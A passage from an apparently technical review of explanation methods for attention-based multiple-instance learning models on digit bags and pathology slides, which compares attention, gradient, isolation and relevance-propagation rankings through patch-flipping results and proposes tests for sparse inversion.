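- **Positive and negative digits.** The digits 4, 6 and 8 count in favour of the label, and 5, 7 and 9 count against it. A bag is positive if it contains more different digits in favour than against.
- **Adjacent pairs.** A bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as a 2 and a 3. A 2 therefore matters only if a 1 or a 3 is present.

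Their score averages two things: how well a method puts the supporting instances at the top, and how well it puts the opposing ones at the bottom. A perfect method scores 1. The attention model gave these results over 30 repetitions:

| Method | Four classes | Positive and negative | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
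| Isolation | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The average score hides how well attention finds supporting instances. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) repeated two of the tasks and reported the score for supporting instances separately. On the four-class bags, attention scored 0.868 for finding the supporting digits and isolation scored 0.879. When they included the opposing digits, attention fell to 0.531 while isolation stayed nearly the same at 0.877. On adjacent pairs, attention scored 0.769 for the supporting digits and isolation scored 0.785. Attention fails on these tasks mainly because it cannot mark evidence against a label. Key instance detection under the OR rule does not require this ability.

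The other half of the study used tissue slides, with an average of about 10,000 patches each. The tasks were to find metastases in lymph nodes, to distinguish two types of lung cancer, to predict papillomavirus (HPV) infection and to predict a mutation in the gene TP53. Hense and colleagues removed patches from the top and averaged the output, so lower values are better:

| Method | Metastases | Lung cancer type | HPV | TP53 |
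|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Isolation | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

These figures are again for the attention model. Relevance propagation did best on every task, by a statistically significant margin. It also did best with a transformer, where its advantage was largest for the TP53 mutation (0.24, compared with 0.73 for isolation). In a transformer, patches exchange information before the model combines them, so testing a patch alone may reveal little about its role in the slide.

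Attention was clearly better than chance at finding metastases but close to useless for HPV. The metastasis task most resembles those in the 2020 experiments, since a few tumour patches decide the label. Hense and colleagues developed this version of relevance propagation themselves and tested it only on slides the model had classified correctly. They also removed patches only from the top of the ranking, which especially penalises methods that find only some of the evidence.

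### Sixty settings, 2026

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, ran a much broader comparison. They tested 60 combinations of ten tissue datasets, two pretrained networks for turning patches into embeddings and three types of bag-level model. The tasks included classification, predicting a number such as the activity of a gene, and predicting survival. They applied patch flipping to six methods and a random order on every held-out test slide.

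Because outputs for different tasks have different units, they also ranked the seven orders on each slide from 1 (best) to 7 and averaged the ranks. Across all settings, isolation had an average rank of 1.8, relevance propagation 2.1 and Integrated Gradients 2.8. Gradient times input, attention and squared gradients had averages between 4.4 and 5.9. In the comparison of effect sizes, these three methods formed one group with the random order.

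The best method depended on the model and the task. Isolation clearly performed best for predicting numbers and for models that process patches in sequence, while relevance propagation performed best for transformers. Attention compared better with the other methods in classification than in other tasks. Gradient times input performed almost as well as relevance propagation on the simple attention model.

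The broad result is convincing because it holds over so many combinations, but some details vary between studies. In 2024, Integrated Gradients did no better than a random order for transformers on three of the four tissue tasks, with average outputs of 0.99 or more. In 2026, it was one of the three best methods overall. The later study used different pretrained networks and perhaps a different transformer, and either could explain the change. The way to find out whether a method works on a particular model is to run the test on that model, as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also recommend.

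In one of their examples, a model that estimates a DNA repair defect in breast cancer, isolation was slightly more faithful than relevance propagation. Both methods highlighted the same part of the tumour as evidence for a high value. Only relevance propagation also separated tissue that pointed to a low value from tissue that made no difference, a distinction that a faithfulness score leaves out.

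### Several sufficient subsets

Real slides often contain redundant evidence. Li and Su measured this redundancy with an attention model trained on BRACS, a dataset of breast tissue slides in seven classes. For each validation slide, they looked for a set of eight patches that on its own preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by no more than 0.05. They then removed those patches and searched the rest of the slide for another such set.

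The slides had an average of 2.2 separate sufficient subsets each, with at least two on 72.67% of slides and at least three on 50.35%. Eight random patches were almost never enough, so the subsets do contain particular evidence. With subsets of 32 patches, the share of slides with at least two fell to 29%, likely because a larger first subset uses up more of the evidence.

This redundancy helps explain the results of a second test, which averages over nine datasets and nine types of model. The scores are macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes, for classification and a ranking measure for survival:

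| Patches selected by | Change when keeping only these | Change when removing these |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |

The model performs worse when it is given only the patches with the most attention, but hardly any worse when those patches are removed. A model with several separate sources of evidence can still use the others when one is removed. Gradient saliency did slightly better than attention on both measures in Li and Su's tests, whereas the squared gradients that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested did no better than attention. The results may differ because Li and Su tested only the top patches, while Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested the whole ranking.

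Redundancy is a serious problem for any method that returns one sparse answer. Suppose a slide has 400 patches, 40 of them cancerous, and the model outputs 1 if any cancerous patch remains and 0 otherwise. One method ranks all 40 cancerous patches at the top, while another finds only one of them and gives the other 399 patches a score of zero, so their order is random.

| Attribution | Output with only the top patch | Average output, highest removed first | Average output, lowest removed first | SRG |
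|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cancerous patches | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One cancerous patch | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |

Both attributions pass the test of keeping only the top patch, and the sparse one is a correct and minimal reason for the label. In patch flipping, the sparse attribution does hardly better than a random order, because nearly the whole slide must be removed before the last cancerous patch is gone. Sparse inversion comes close to this case when the penalty is strong. If it fades the other 39 cancerous patches to black, the network cannot distinguish them from faded background and gives them all the same attention score.

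To find more of the evidence, Li and Su removed the patches already found and searched again until the prediction changed. Sparse inversion could be repeated in the same way, with a full search each time, and would produce a list of separate reasons instead of one heatmap.

A list of this kind can also show whether the model needs two regions together or whether either one is enough, which a heatmap cannot show when both regions have high scores. In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) object that heatmaps in general do not explain how a model combines evidence from different regions. Their method measures how closely a model's behaviour matches human-readable rules.

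### Training the model to give better explanations

All these tests are applied to a model that is already trained. If its attention is a poor explanation, another option is to train the model differently. One reason to do so is that attention can be unstable during training. Ye and colleagues tested four attention-based methods on two slide datasets and found that the attention scores keep oscillating from one pass over the training data to the next. The patches that look important can therefore depend on when training stopped.

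Chraki and colleagues train the model with two sets of attention scores. The main set makes the prediction as usual. The other is a counterfactual copy, which has to stay close to the main set but lead to a different prediction. Both use the same embeddings and the same classifier, so only the attention can cause the difference. If $u_j$ and $u_j^{\text{cf}}$ are the raw scores of patch $j$ in the two sets, training minimises

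$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{diff}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|u_j-u_j^{\text{cf}}\big|$$

The first term is the usual loss for the bag's label. The second is small when the main attention gives much more support to the correct class than the copy does. The third is an L1 penalty on the change in attention, which tends to limit the change to the scores of a few patches. After training, the main scores are meant to mark evidence for the label, and the copy's scores are meant to mark evidence against it.

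On the adjacent pairs, the score for supporting digits rose from 0.769 with ordinary attention to 0.857. On the four-class bags it stayed at 0.868, and the combined score rose from 0.531 to 0.897 entirely because the copy can mark opposing digits. On the lymph node slides, the match between attention and tumour labels rose from 0.932 to 0.948 with the L1 penalty, but fell to 0.917 with another distance measure that gave better predictions on harder tasks. So the benefit for finding key instances is small where ordinary attention already does well.

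Chraki and colleagues also removed patches in order of importance on breast cancer slides. The new model's confidence fell smoothly, while the ordinary model's curve was irregular. But they ranked patches by the difference between the two sets of attention for the new model and by attention alone for the ordinary one, so part of the improvement may come from the better ranking rule. An earlier method from the same group, in Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*, compares the learned attention with random attention during training. According to the later paper, this method's removal curve was similar to the new model's, but its predictions were less accurate.

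Li and Su add a separate selector that learns which patches to use. It compares each patch with eight written descriptions of tissue features, such as "mitotic activity". Let $r_{im}$ be how well patch $i$ matches description $m$, and $\pi_i$ a number between 0 and 1 that says how far the selector includes the patch. The selection covers the description to the degree

$$v_m=1-\prod_i(1-\pi_i r_{im})$$

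This is a gradual version of the OR rule. Once one included patch matches a description well, further matches add little, so the selector picks patches with different features instead of more examples of the same one.

In the main test, keeping only the selected patches changed the score by +0.004 and removing them changed it by −0.176, a large improvement over attention. The more detailed results do not fit the +0.004 figure. On BRACS, the attention model with the selector scored 0.703 on whole slides but 0.430 on the selected patches alone. For lung cancer types, the scores were 0.917 and 0.500. The drop of 0.176 after removal is easier to believe, since training pushes the model to depend on the patches it selects.

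For the same reason, neither approach explains a model that already exists. Both replace it with another model that uses the evidence differently.

### What the results imply for sparse inversion

Attention did poorly in these tests, and sparse inversion may too, because it takes its final scores from the same attention network. But the search changes those scores, and no published test shows how often it improves the ranking in real bags, as in bag A, or moves a key instance down, as in bag B.

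The gradient results are also mixed evidence about sparse inversion. Squared gradients, which use the derivative at a single point, were among the least faithful methods in the 60 settings. Integrated Gradients, which uses derivatives at many points, did much better. Sparse inversion also computes many gradients, so the poor results for a single gradient are not evidence against it. But Integrated Gradients adds up the contributions along its path, while sparse inversion uses only the bag it ends with, so the better results may not carry over either.

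Isolation beat attention on the colon images and had the best average rank in 2026. Attention times evidence did even better in the removal tests of 2024. Both methods need little compute for the simple attention model, so sparse inversion should outperform them, not only attention, to justify its 100 or 200 updates.

A direct test would be straightforward on digits or the colon images. It would run the search, rank the original patches by their new scores, and apply patch flipping to the original bag, because that is the bag the model classified. Besides the uniform darkening described earlier, another control, based on the idea of Adebayo and colleagues, would compute the gradients for the search with a randomly weighted copy of the model, then read the attention scores from the trained model. If the ranking were just as good, the direction of the search would have contributed nothing.
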